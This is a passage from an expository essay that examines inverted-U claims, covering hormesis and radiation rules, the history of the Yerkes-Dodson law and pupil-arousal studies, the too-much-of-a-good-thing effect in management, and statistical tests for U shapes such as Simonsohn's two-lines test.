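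Calabrese had interviewed the NCI scientists before starting work. He contacted them again after Crump's letter, and they confirmed his account of their method in writing. He also surveyed other laboratories and found none that used the method Crump had assumed. He said Crump's method added eight times as much variability and so made the effect statistically insignificant. Mushak considered both methods plausible and thought a robust effect should appear with either one.

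Calabrese has the better evidence on what the NCI did, because the people who ran the tests agree with him. Mushak's worry about robustness is weaker, since adding enough noise can hide any modest real effect. However, an independent check is still impossible without the lost data, and the growth of yeast exposed to cancer drugs is little evidence of how pollution affects people.

### One outcome or overall benefit?

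Even an undisputed hormetic curve covers only one outcome. In *Ideological toxicology*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette separates three claims made under the name of hormesis. The first is that some low doses have a beneficial or adaptive effect on some outcome, which she accepts as true and uncontroversial. The second is that this generalises across species, outcomes and chemicals. The third is that regulators should assume hormesis by default. She argues that defenders often answer attacks on the second and third claims with evidence for the first, which would hold even for a chemical that made fingernails grow faster but also caused cancer.

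Low doses of cadmium may protect one organ but harm another. In one experiment, rats given low doses had fewer testicular tumours, although the difference was not statistically significant, and significantly more prostate tumours. A study of more than 8,700 adults also found that diabetes and prediabetes were more common in people with more cadmium in their urine. *Hormesis* (2006), an assessment of cancer risk, examined cadmium and three other agents that researchers had called hormetic: radiation, dioxin and a group of chemicals found in soot. In each case, the study that reported hormesis in one organ also provided evidence against it in other organs or for similar carcinogens.

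A benefit to one person can also come with harm to another. Studies have linked 1.2 to 2.2 alcoholic drinks a day to lower mortality in adults, but also to more breast cancer. As little as half a drink a day during pregnancy has been linked to behavioural problems in children.

The obvious remedy is to add up all the effects, but a total can mislead as well. In a study of dioxin in rats, tumours of the liver, lung, tongue and nose increased, while those of the pituitary, uterus, breast, pancreas and adrenal gland decreased. Thayer and colleagues say that no single type of tumour followed a U-shaped curve, but the total did. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented numbers:

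| Dose | Liver tumours | Breast tumours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Low | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| High | 20 | 6 | 26 |

Both columns of tumours are monotone, but their sum falls and then rises. If the tumours were equally serious, the rats' overall risk really would be lowest at the medium dose. The dioxin study cannot establish this, because more of the rats on the high dose died early, and they weighed less, which by itself reduces some kinds of tumour. Pathologists also examined the rats on low and medium doses less thoroughly, so they may have missed tumours in the groups that seemed to benefit.

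Shrader-Frechette adds that overcompensation uses metabolic energy, and that this loss could outweigh the benefit in the long run. Calabrese replies that hormesis describes the shape of a response, which does not have to be beneficial. That avoids the objection, but it also means that the frequency of hormesis does not directly show what is good for an organism. Thayer and colleagues point out that "stimulation" can mean higher blood pressure or faster cell division.

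Hormesis is also hard to apply in policy because no regulator can control everyone's total exposure closely enough to keep it at the best dose. Calabrese and Baldwin themselves estimate that this dose is on average a fifth of the NOAEL, so five equally potent chemicals at that dose could together do harm if their effects add up. Shrader-Frechette also points out that polluters would profit from looser limits. Calabrese has disclosed funding from the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation, and says the sponsors had no part in the research.

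### Radiation rules in 2025 and 2026

Scientists have not settled the argument. Calabrese (2017), in *Hormesis commonly observed in the assessment of aneuploidy in yeast*, gave a preliminary estimate of 65 to 80% for the frequency of hormesis among chemicals that can leave yeast cells with the wrong number of chromosomes. In a September 2025 letter in *Science*, *Response to Calabrese and Selby “Mistakes discovered”*, Little and colleagues answered a challenge to established methods of assessing cancer risk.

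In May 2025, a US executive order called the linear model for radiation "flawed" and directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider specific radiation limits instead. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports that the commission nevertheless kept the linear model in the rules it proposed in 2026, because no alternative had enough scientific agreement. Recent large studies of nuclear workers suggest that low doses raise the risk of cancer.

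The commission proposed to drop ALARA, the principle that nuclear operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The legal limit for the public would stay at 100 millirem a year above background radiation, but operators would no longer have to reduce doses that were already below 25 millirem. In late August 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the commission was preparing to go ahead. The proposal does not depend on hormesis, because a regulator can accept that every dose carries some risk and still decide that the smallest risks are not worth the cost of removing.

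Judging by the commission's own figures, data on people are unlikely to settle which model is right. The commission estimates that 100 millirem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. On the linear model, 25 millirem a year would then add about 0.09 percentage points. A threshold model might predict no change, and a hormetic model a small fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.09-point increase, researchers would need to follow two groups of more than three million people each, alike except in their radiation dose, until they died.

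### Hormesis and Bateson's rule

Hormesis supports Bateson's rule less strongly than the shape of its curve suggests, because the organism doesn't need the substance. An animal that gets no selenium, an essential nutrient, is deprived in Bateson's sense and eventually dies, but it can be healthy with no dioxin. At the best dose of a hormetic substance, an organism may reach 130 to 160% of its untreated level.

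Hormesis shows that some harmful things help in small amounts. Even if every poison were hormetic, it would not follow that every good thing becomes harmful in large amounts. These experiments vary the dose of a poison and measure its effect on good things, namely growth, survival and freedom from disease. A hormetic curve shows which dose produces the most growth, but not whether an organism can have too much growth, let alone too much health.

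## Does performance really peak at a middle level of arousal?

The best-known inverted U in psychology relates performance to arousal, meaning how alert or agitated a person or animal is, from drowsy to panicked. Performance is said to improve as arousal rises to an optimum and get worse beyond it. Textbooks call this the Yerkes-Dodson law, and one caption, Macmillan's *Figure 4.9 The Yerkes-Dodson Law*, describes it as "very straightforward". The law is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, two Harvard researchers who published an experiment on mice in 1908. They did not measure arousal, and on the easiest of their three tasks, mice learned fastest with the strongest shock.

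### Forty mice and two boxes

In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) tested how the strength of a punishment affects the speed of learning in "dancing" mice, a strain that tends to whirl in circles. Each mouse faced a white passageway and a black one, and had to enter the white one whichever side it was on. If it started into the black one, the experimenter gave it an electric shock through wires in the floor. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it had gone three days without an error. Its score was the number of tests it took before those three days began, so a lower score means faster learning.

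Yerkes and Dodson expected mice to learn faster as the shock grew stronger, until it was strong enough to injure them. In their first set of experiments, however, the middle shock worked best. They then made the two boxes differ more in brightness, mainly to save time, and found that the strongest shock worked best. To check whether the difficulty of the task explained the contradiction, they ran a third set in which the boxes were hard to tell apart. The table gives the average number of tests the mice needed.

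| Shock (units) | Easy task (4 mice per shock) | Medium task (4 per shock) | Hard task (2 per shock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or 135 | 82.5 | 187+ | 255 |
| 195 | 65 | – | 120 |
| 255 | 50 | – | 155 |
| 300 | – | 80 | – |
| 375 | 55 | – | 195 |
| 420 | 42.5 | – | – |
| 500 | – | 155 | – |

The figure of 187+ is a minimum. Only one of those four mice had learned the task when the experimenters stopped after 200 tests, and the average counts the other three as if they had needed exactly 200.

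On the easy task, mice learned almost twice as fast with the strongest shock as with the weakest. The trend reversed slightly at 375 units, but Yerkes and Dodson attributed this to the small number of animals and thought the curve would probably have been regular with ten mice per shock level. Yet they called the hard-task results conclusive, although those came from only eight mice, two at each shock level. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, a later review, notes that the 1908 paper contains no statistical analysis.

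Yerkes and Dodson's main conclusion was that the best shock gets weaker as the task gets harder. It was 420 units for the easy task, 300 for the medium one and 195 for the hard one. But they did not test the same range of shocks on all three tasks. On the medium task, performance declined at 500 units, a shock they never tried on the easy task because they did not want to injure the animals. Performance on the easy task might have declined at 500 too. They recognized this and offered their conclusion about easy tasks tentatively. They also admitted that with only three shocks on the medium task, they might have missed the best one.

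The shape of the hard-task curve depends on how learning is scored. Nieuwenhuis (2024), in *Arousal and performance*, mentions a re-analysis in which the curve became a straight line when learning speed was defined differently. The original score is sensitive to late errors. A mouse that makes its last error on day 11 scores 110. A single additional error on day 14, after two perfect days, would raise its score to 140, even though the mouse has hardly learned less.

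### How shock became stress

For about forty years, psychologists used "Yerkes-Dodson law" to mean the finding that task difficulty changes how arousal affects performance. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* cites examples from the first half of the twentieth century, including Harry Harlow's remark that intense shocks may help a monkey learn a simple avoidance response but stop it from solving a moderately complex problem.

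The meaning changed in the 1950s. Physiologists had recently discovered that a network in the brainstem, the ascending reticular activating system, regulates how awake the brain is. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, proposed that behaviour is most effective at a middle level of this arousal. He illustrated this with a single inverted U, leaving out task difficulty. Nieuwenhuis therefore thinks "Hebb's curve" would be a better name for what textbooks now teach.

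Other researchers still studied task difficulty but varied motivation instead of shock. In 1957, the psychologist Peter Broadhurst held rats under water for up to eight seconds before letting them swim through a maze where they had to pick the brighter exit. The longer the delay, the more the rats presumably wanted to get out. Broadhurst's 1959 paper on task difficulty and motivation was subtitled "the Yerkes-Dodson Law revived". In 1965, W. P. Brown published a critique, "The Yerkes-Dodson Law Repealed".

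Teigen (1994) traced the law's history in *Yerkes-Dodson* and found that later writers had replaced shock with reward, drive, anxiety, tension or stress, and learning with performance, memory or coping. They often left out task difficulty, and they attributed their versions to Yerkes and Dodson. Teigen thinks the law could change so easily because the basic concepts of motivation and emotion are vague. Later writers miscited his paper too. Teigen (2017) reported in *En artikkel for alle årstider* that more than 200 works had cited it, but that the share citing it correctly had fallen as the number grew.

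Later accounts have changed even the basic facts of the experiment. *Future Portrait of the Athletic Brain*, a 2020 article on sport, says that the animals were rats and that the results of the difficult task fitted a parabola well. In The Psychologist's *Y is for… Yerkes–Dodson law* (2018), a reader applies the law to "pressure" and suggests that the tennis player Roger Federer knows his own optimum.

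The popular version of the law matters most at work, where it implies that some stress is good for employees' performance. In *From law to folklore*, Corbett examined the evidence for this use of the law and found it inadequate. He also considered how the law's simple graph had helped make it popular. An experiment in which a moderate shock teaches a mouse to avoid a black box is very weak evidence about how deadlines affect employees, because the shock is also the mouse's only way of knowing that black is wrong.

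### Replications, and a curve that fits too much

*Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* lists several replications of the 1908 findings. Dodson repeated the work with kittens in 1915, Broadhurst and a later team used rats, and three groups tested people between 1982 and 2002, one of them with caffeine. These experiments support the idea that the best level of stimulation depends on the task. They are weaker evidence for a single law of arousal, because shock, lack of air and caffeine may not affect an animal in the same way.

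Results can also fit the law too easily. Suppose an experimenter compares people's performance at two levels of arousal. Better performance at the higher level can be explained as being on the rising side of the curve, worse performance as being on the falling side, and no difference as being near the top. Unless the experimenter knows beforehand where the two levels lie on the curve, no result can count against the law.

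Researchers sometimes explain their results by where participants might have been on the curve. In *A decrease in physiological arousal accompanied by stable behavioral performance*, participants were more aroused at the start of a memory test than later on, but recalled just as much. The researchers inferred that everyone had stayed within the optimal part of the curve. In *Spectral signature and behavioral consequence of spontaneous shifts of pupil-linked arousal*, Podvalny and colleagues (2021) found that arousal had the opposite effect on reaction times to the one reported in an earlier study. They suggested that the tasks might have differed, or that the two studies might have sampled opposite sides of the curve.

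Nieuwenhuis points out that volunteers in a laboratory rarely become very drowsy or very agitated, so an experimenter can find a straight line even where the full relationship is an inverted U. This explanation may be correct, but it can also excuse any failure to find the curve. A fairer test measures each person at many levels of arousal, so that both sides of the curve can appear.

### What pupils show

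Pupil size makes such a test possible. In constant light, a person's pupils widen and narrow slightly from moment to moment, partly because of activity in the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline across the brain. An eye tracker can record these changes before each trial without disturbing the participant.

Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam carried out the most extensive study of this kind in people, published as *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance* (2024). They describe the earlier human evidence as "mixed at best". Their participants did six tasks that involved detecting or distinguishing faint sights or sounds against background noise. Each person completed about 3,500 trials over several hours, and the researchers adjusted the noise so that people were right about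 75% of the time.

The researchers sorted each person's trials into 20 equal groups by the size of the pupil just before the trial, which gives about 175 trials per group. For each group they calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A person who reports a target on 75% of the trials that contain one and 25% of the trials that do not scores 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. Someone who says "yes" more often without seeing any better raises both rates, so the measure separates sensitivity from willingness to guess.

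Sensitivity was highest and responses were fastest when pupils were of middling size. The pattern held for sights and sounds, in both detection and discrimination tasks. It mostly remained when the researchers removed gradual changes over the session, such as those due to tiredness. In every case a quadratic curve fitted better than a straight line. A quadratic can also fit better when performance only levels off, so this comparison does not prove a downturn. Stricter tests for an inverted U address this weakness. Still, the consistency across tasks makes this much better evidence than the averages of two to four mice.

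### A circuit that could produce the curve

The Amsterdam team also built a computer model of a brain circuit that would behave like this. In the model, two groups of neurons collect evidence, one for each possible answer, and compete until one wins. Arousal reaches them through two kinds of inhibitory cell:

- **SST cells** suppress both groups of evidence-collecting neurons, which makes them less sensitive to what the person sees or hears.
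- **VIP cells** suppress the SST cells, and so release the evidence-collecting neurons.

Arousal excites both VIP and SST cells. At first the VIP cells have the greater effect, so the evidence-collecting neurons become more sensitive as arousal rises. Once the VIP cells reach their maximum firing rate, arousal continues to drive the SST cells harder, so suppression returns and performance falls.

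The invented numbers below show the arithmetic. Each unit of arousal adds 1 unit of drive to the SST cells and also makes the VIP cells remove 2 units, up to a total of 6 removed.

| Arousal | Drive to SST cells | Removed by VIP cells | Change in suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

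The evidence-collecting neurons are least suppressed at 3, where the VIP cells reach their limit. Beyond that point, the difference between the two effects falls, even though neither effect ever decreases.

Some of the model's assumptions about the brain still need testing in animals, by recording from these cells or switching them off. Nieuwenhuis also points out that the model puts the best level of arousal in the same place whatever the task, whereas earlier studies found that it is higher for easier tasks. The model therefore reproduces Hebb's curve but doesn't explain what Yerkes and Dodson reported. *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing* (Sörensen et al., 2022) reports a closer match to their findings in an artificial neural network for vision. When the researchers turned up the strength of all the network's responses together,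 to imitate arousal, performance peaked at a medium setting on hard tasks and at a higher one on easy tasks.

### The peak can move

If there is one best level of arousal, a drug that pushes people beyond it should leave them only on the falling side of the curve. *Adaptive arousal regulation* (Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 28 men, whose data partly overlap with those of the 2024 study. On separate days, each man took a placebo, atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline and dopamine, or donepezil, which raises acetylcholine. Each completed about 6,300 trials across four visual tasks.

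Donepezil had no measurable effect on arousal. Atomoxetine raised heart rate and blood pressure and made pupils about 13% larger. Performance on atomoxetine still followed an inverted U, but the whole curve moved towards larger pupils, so a pupil size above the middle of a man's range on placebo could be in the middle of his range on the drug. The researchers conclude that performance depends on arousal relative to a person's current state, although very drowsy or very agitated states may still be worse overall.

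Atomoxetine also slightly improved the men's ability to distinguish stimuli, mostly in one task. The researchers suggest that the men had been a little under-aroused on placebo, as often happens in long experiments. They acknowledge that it is "notoriously difficult" to say where a person starts on the curve, so even in this careful study they had to place people on it after seeing the results.

### Later and conflicting results

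Whether researchers find a curve can depend on whether they correct for time spent on the task. Van den Brink and colleagues (2016), in *Pupil Diameter Tracks Lapses of Attention*, had 28 people do a long attention task. Attention and pupil size both declined as the session went on, so the two had a strong straight-line relationship. The researchers found that attention was worst when pupils were unusually small or large only after they removed the effect of time.

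In Sorić's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Tracking Behavioral and Physiological Dynamics in Perceptual Decisions during Sustained Attention*, 72 people spent about half an hour judging which of two images had more contrast. Their performance improved while their pupils shrank. Among the 35 people who had received full instructions, pupil size was unrelated to performance. Among the 37 who had to work out the rules for themselves, pupil size and response time had an inverted-U relationship, even after Sorić controlled for time on the task. She suggests that the curve may appear mainly when a task is more demanding.

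Another 2026 study, *Tracing Pupils and Performance*, tested the role of difficulty directly. Sixty people at the University of Amsterdam distinguished sounds in an easy and a hard version of a task, getting about 90% and 70% of answers right, respectively. The researchers found an inverted U overall but no evidence that difficulty moved its peak. This supports Hebb's curve and counts against the original law, at least for this task and these two levels of difficulty.

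The same study separated fast changes in arousal from slow ones. The curve became stronger when the researchers removed fluctuations with cycles longer than 100 seconds, and it disappeared when they kept only those fluctuations, the slowest they measured. Yet the popular law is usually about slow changes, such as a stressful week or a nervous afternoon before an exam.

Results also differ with the measure of arousal. Hulsey and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, found that mice were most likely to be in their best-performing state when their pupils were medium-sized. But when the researchers measured arousal by face movement, the mice were more likely to be in that state the more their faces moved. They argue that face movement misses differences at the high end, where the animals are running and their faces move all the time.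 A measure that levels off while arousal is still rising can hide a drop in performance, as can an experiment with no high doses.

Much of the human evidence comes from a few connected research groups in Amsterdam and Leiden. Steijger, Noorman, Beerendonk and colleagues (2026) again found an inverted U in both accuracy and speed in *Arousal Selectively Modulates Recurrent but Not Feedforward Processing*, but replications by unconnected groups would be stronger evidence.

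### The version that survives

The best-supported claim is limited to simple perceptual tasks, in which people often do best when their arousal is near the middle of the range it naturally drifts across over seconds or a minute or two. Older, more limited evidence suggests that the level of punishment at which animals learn best is lower for hard discriminations than for easy ones. These are separate findings, and the 2026 experiment on difficulty is a reason not to combine them into one law.

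The pupil studies do not test the popular claim that each person does their best work under a moderate level of stress or pressure. Their participants sat in a laboratory while their arousal drifted by itself or changed with a drug, and nobody put them under pressure. The University of Amsterdam's (2024) statement on the 2024 study nonetheless opened with advice for students about to take a test, and in it one of the researchers spoke of uses in education and high-stakes professions. Such uses would need experiments that vary pressure itself over a wide range and measure people's actual work.

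High arousal may also be useful for things that these tasks do not measure. Nieuwenhuis describes a theory from 1959 that high arousal narrows attention to a few stimuli. Narrowed attention hurts performance in most psychology experiments, but it can help someone in danger concentrate on the most urgent information and act quickly. Another theory is that high arousal makes people abandon their current task and explore, which could help them escape. The best level of arousal for a laboratory task, such as spotting a faint pattern on a screen, may therefore be a poor level for an emergency.

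Arousal still fits Bateson's rule better than vitamin B12 does, because more arousal can clearly worsen some kinds of performance. But Bateson wrote of an optimum quantity, and the atomoxetine experiment suggests that the optimum for arousal changes. Participants performed best at a larger pupil size on the drug than on placebo, so a target based on their placebo results would have been too low on the drug.

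## Can a person have too much of a good trait?

Psychologists have reported inverted Us for lasting qualities such as optimism and conscientiousness, as well as for arousal, which changes from minute to minute. Adam Grant and Barry Schwartz (2011) make the broadest claim of this kind in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, where they argue that every positive trait, state or experience has costs, which may outweigh its benefits at high levels. They start from Aristotle, who placed each virtue between a deficiency and an excess. Their claim is also close to Bateson's rule, but it applies to people's traits and states as well as to things they take in.

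Grant and Schwartz cite studies from many fields to support the idea that a person can have too much of a good trait. Among people with HIV, those with moderate optimism later had the highest counts of the immune cells that the virus attacks. Australians in their sixties who volunteered a moderate amount reported higher well-being than those who volunteered very little or a great deal. In a large consumer-goods company, business units did better when their management teams put more emphasis on learning, but only up to a point. Students offered different numbers of pens were most likely to buy one when they had about ten to choose from.

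Only the pen experiment varied the supposed good and measured the effect. In the other three studies, people at the high end may have differed in some other way. For example, someone may volunteer 20 hours a week because they are lonely. Many studies of this kind also have a statistical weakness that makes it hard to tell whether a benefit turns into a harm or just stops growing.

### A principle for all of management

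*The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management* (Pierce and Aguinis, 2013) proposes, as a principle for the whole discipline, that "all seemingly monotonic positive relations" eventually stop being positive, at a point that depends on the context. It reviews eight areas of research, from leadership to corporate diversification. In one set of studies, people described both too little and too much assertiveness as weaknesses in a leader, and ratings of leaders' competence followed an inverted U.

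Conscientiousness was a harder case, because many psychologists regarded it as the personality trait that best predicts success at work. Pierce and Aguinis cite a 2010 study in which job performance peaked at a middle level of conscientiousness. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained an additional 9% of the differences in performance between workers. A 2011 study also found a peak, at a lower level of conscientiousness in simple jobs than in complex ones.

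However, Pierce and Aguinis also count a benefit that levels off as "too much of a good thing", on the grounds that any further effort is wasted. Suppose a good yields 10(1 − 2⁻ˣ) points of benefit, the saturating curve from the first section, and each unit takes effort worth 1 point. The net benefit is 5.5 points at 2 units, 5.75 at 3 and 5.4 at 4, so a manager should stop at about 3. This optimum exists only because each unit takes effort, and the good never does any harm, whereas Bateson claimed that the excess itself is toxic.

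Like the Yerkes-Dodson law, the principle is also hard to refute, because when studies of the same trait conflict, Pierce and Aguinis can reply that each one sampled a different part of the curve. Researchers can address this by testing specifically for a downturn.

### How a quadratic regression invents a peak

Most researchers have used a test that such a curve can easily pass. They fit the quadratic y = a + bx + cx² to their data and check whether c is negative and statistically significant. If it is, and the peak lies within the range of the data, they report an inverted U.

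The natural logarithm shows what can go wrong. It rises more and more slowly but never falls. The table compares its values with those of y = 1.42 + 0.0738x − 0.000447x², the quadratic that best fits them at the whole numbers from 1 to 100.

| x | True value, ln x | Fitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| 40 | 3.69 | 3.66 |
| 60 | 4.09 | 4.24 |
| 80 | 4.38 | 4.47 |
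| 90 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 4.33 |

The fitted curve peaks at about 83 and then falls, although the true values keep rising. The squared term is almost 14 standard errors below zero, so a researcher using the usual test would wrongly report a highly significant inverted U, and more data would make that result look more certain.

The error arises because the slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate. The logarithm is steep at first and then almost straight. A quadratic that bends sharply enough to fit the early part must keep bending at the same rate, so it turns downwards instead of levelling off.

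*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, reports simulations of how often the quadratic test detects a U that isn't there. Under realistic conditions, this false-positive rate can be 100%. The test can also miss a real U, however large the sample is.

*With or Without U?*, by the economists Lind and Mehlum, had already argued that the usual test was flawed and proposed a stricter one, which requires the fitted curve to slope significantly upwards at one end of the data and downwards at the other. Simonsohn objects that applying this test to a fitted quadratic is valid only if the true relationship is also quadratic. In the logarithm example, the slope of the fitted curve at x = 100 is more than four standard errors below zero, so the stricter test would also wrongly report a peak.

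### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative follows directly from the definition of an inverted U. If y first rises with x and later falls, then a straight line through the low values of x should slope upwards and another through the high values should slope downwards. The hard part is deciding where to divide the data. In the version that Simonsohn published as *Two Lines* (2018), the procedure is:

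1. Fit a flexible curve that can take whatever shape the data suggest.
2. Find the highest point of that curve, leaving out its two ends.
3. Mark the stretch around this point where the curve is too close to its maximum to tell the difference, and divide the data provisionally in the middle of that stretch.
4. Fit a line on each side and compare the strength of the evidence for the two slopes. Then move the breakpoint so that the weaker line gets more of the data.
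5. Fit the two lines again. Report an inverted U only if the left line rises, the right line falls, and both slopes are statistically significant.

Simonsohn calls the fourth step "Robin Hood" because it takes data from the stronger line and gives them to the weaker one. If the left slope is 6 standard errors from zero and the right slope only 2, the breakpoint moves so that 2/(6 + 2), or a quarter, of the observations in the flat stretch lie to its left. The right line gains observations, which makes a real decline easier to detect.

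Each line in the test estimates only the average slope on its side of the break, so the true relationship does not have to consist of two straight lines. The lines do not have to meet either. Forcing them to meet would let data on one side influence the slope on the other, which Simonsohn found can produce many false positives. With the logarithm, both lines slope upwards wherever the break is, so the test correctly finds no peak.

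Soon after Simonsohn posted the test in 2017, Yair Heller found that it gave false positives about 20% of the time in an example where the data rose, then levelled off, and were noisier in the flat part. Simonsohn fixed the problem by using robust standard errors, which do not assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The journal published a two-page corrigendum to the 2018 article in December 2019. The software page for *twolines*, updated in April 2026, still describes the Robin Hood procedure.

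Other criticisms concern the foundations of the method. In *Post-publication review succeeds again!* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman praised the exchange with Heller but said he doesn't accept the framework of significance tests and false-positive rates behind the method. In a comment on the same post, Dean Eckles noted that Simonsohn had supported the test with simulations and informal arguments but no mathematical proof.

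Ganz (2022), in *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood*, proposed an alternative to the two-lines test. It fits and compares three curves: one that can never change direction, one that must change direction exactly once, and one that can change direction many times. In more than 200,000 simulated datasets based on 405 different curves, it was better than the two-lines test at both controlling false positives and detecting real inverted Us. Combining the two methods improved the results further.

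A failed two-lines test also doesn't prove there is no downturn. If few people in a sample have very high levels of a trait, the right-hand line may be too imprecise to reveal a real decline. A flat or uncertain right-hand line therefore means that nobody has yet shown harm from excess. A right-hand line that rises significantly is much stronger evidence against such harm.

### Too much talent

The best-known dispute over such a test concerns sport. In *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) argued that a team can have too many stars, because top players compete for status and so coordinate less well. They cited a precedent from poultry research, where colonies with too many dominant, highly productive hens laid fewer eggs because the birds fought.

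Most people do not think a team can have too much talent. When Swaab and colleagues asked 37 people to predict a company's performance from its share of top talent, the participants predicted that performance would keep rising until the share reached 100%. Another group, asked to pick a national football team, chose stars for almost 10 of the 11 positions on average.

The researchers then examined real teams. They looked at ten seasons of the US National Basketball Association and counted a player as a top talent if he was in the top third of the league for estimated wins added, a measure of how many victories he contributes. In football, they measured talent as the share of a national squad who played for one of the world's richest clubs. Quadratic regressions gave an inverted U for both sports. The researchers predicted no downturn in baseball, where players depend less on one another,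 and found none.

The football result was fragile from the start. The coefficients imply a peak at a talent share of 53% to 60%, depending on the version of the analysis, but the average national squad had a share of only 7%, so very few teams can have been past the peak.

*Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, 2014) used the study to introduce an early version of the two-lines test, which split the data at the peak of the fitted quadratic and tested the slope on each side. When Nelson and Simonsohn contacted Swaab's team, it proposed running the test on all three sports. The decline at high levels of talent was no longer significant in football (p = 0.53), but in basketball the second line sloped significantly downwards (p = 0.026).

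The basketball result did not hold up either. In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset of 297 team-seasons and found the same significant quadratic, peaking at a talent share of 52%, but only 27 team-seasons lay beyond that peak. When they set the breakpoint with the Robin Hood procedure instead, the second line was flat.

They then collected data on 1,417 team-seasons from 64 seasons. The quadratic again showed an inverted U, but its peak had moved to a 62% share of top players, near the upper end of the data, with only 13 team-seasons beyond it. In the two-lines test, the second line now rose significantly (p = 0.013). Its slope was 0.31, so a team with a 10-percentage-point larger share of top players tended to have a win rate about 3 percentage points higher, or two to three extra wins in an 82-game season.

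A logarithmic curve usually fit the data better than a quadratic. Gula and colleagues also tried other definitions of talent, other measures of skill and separate periods of the league's history, and found little evidence of a downturn in any of them. Talent in basketball has diminishing returns, as expected when a team's win rate cannot exceed 100%. The 37 people who had predicted that more talent would always help were right about the direction of the effect.

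### Using AI at work

A 2025 article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* proposed an inverted U for artificial intelligence, claiming that people are most creative when they use it moderately. Two of its three studies were experiments. In the third, creative workers rated how much they used AI on a scale from 1 to 7, and a week later their supervisors rated their creativity. A quadratic regression on 188 worker-supervisor pairs put the peak at 4.5.

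Simonsohn's *Bending Over Backwards* (2025) reanalysed the third study with the two-lines test and found no significant inverted U (p = 0.81). Even if the true curve was quadratic, the data were too imprecise to rule out that creativity kept rising with AI use. The quadratic term was also not significant when the researchers left out all their control variables, which their registered plan had not specified.

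Workers who hardly used AI caused the apparent decline among heavy users. About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 for AI use, where creativity rose steeply with use, while fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Fitting the quadratic to the large group of low scorers made it turn down at the high end. When Simonsohn removed the workers who scored below 2, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

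The reanalysis does not show that heavy use of AI is good for creativity, and it does not address the two experiments. The article's author told Simonsohn that quadratic regression is the mainstream test for U shapes in his field. Simonsohn has the impression that most papers in leading psychology journals now also report a two-lines test, but he has not counted them.

### Downturns that survive

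Some inverted Us do pass stricter tests. One of the most cited comes from a 2005 economics paper, which reported that industries produce the most patents at a middle level of competition. Nelson and Simonsohn found in 2014 that the second line, fitted to the higher levels of competition, sloped downwards (p < 0.0001).

Gelman (2025), in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation*, reached the same result by another route. He used a "hinge", a smooth curve that joins two straight lines:

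y = a + b₀(x − x₀) + (b₁ − b₀)·δ·ln(1 + e^((x − x₀)/δ))

Well to the left of x₀, the last term is close to zero and the slope is b₀. Well to the right, the last term adds b₁ − b₀, making the slope b₁. The constant δ controls how gradual the bend is. Unlike a quadratic, a hinge can bend without turning down, so the fitted b₁ can be positive, zero or negative.

Gelman fitted the hinge to 354 observations from 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, allowing for differences between industries and years. He then drew 4,000 plausible values of b₁ from the fitted model, and all were negative. He concluded that the original paper was right about the shape but "got kinda lucky" in finding it with a quadratic. He had to choose δ himself, and the computation sometimes ran into problems with other values.

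He still does not accept that too much competition reduces innovation. The study measured innovation by a weighted count of patents and competition by average profit margins, and some patterns are strange, such as the large number of furniture patents. A correct test can show that one measured quantity falls as another rises, but not that the quantities measure what the researchers intended.

*The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences* also reports a clear downturn, using the two-lines test on data from more than 16,000 single women from many countries. The importance they gave to a partner's wish to have children rose with age until 30 and fell afterwards, and both slopes were highly significant. The test could not account for differences between countries because it does not yet work with multilevel models, which researchers use for such data.

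### Conscientiousness and intelligence

For conscientiousness, later work contradicts the studies that Pierce and Aguinis relied on. In *No evidence of a curvilinear relation between conscientiousness and relationship, work, and health outcomes*, Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko (2019) found no evidence that the trait's benefits reverse, or even noticeably fade, in very conscientious people.

Carter and colleagues argued in 2014 that standard methods of scoring personality tests can hide an inverted-U relationship. These methods assume that more conscientious people will agree more strongly with an item such as "I keep my desk tidy". But an extremely conscientious person might disagree because the statement is too mild to describe them. Some of the most conscientious people would then get middling scores, making the top of the scale less accurate.

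Pierce and Aguinis raise the related objection that a narrow range of scores can conceal a downturn. If an employer hires only conscientious people, for example, researchers have little chance to compare the whole range. This is a fair criticism of many workplace studies, but it applies less to samples that represent a whole population.

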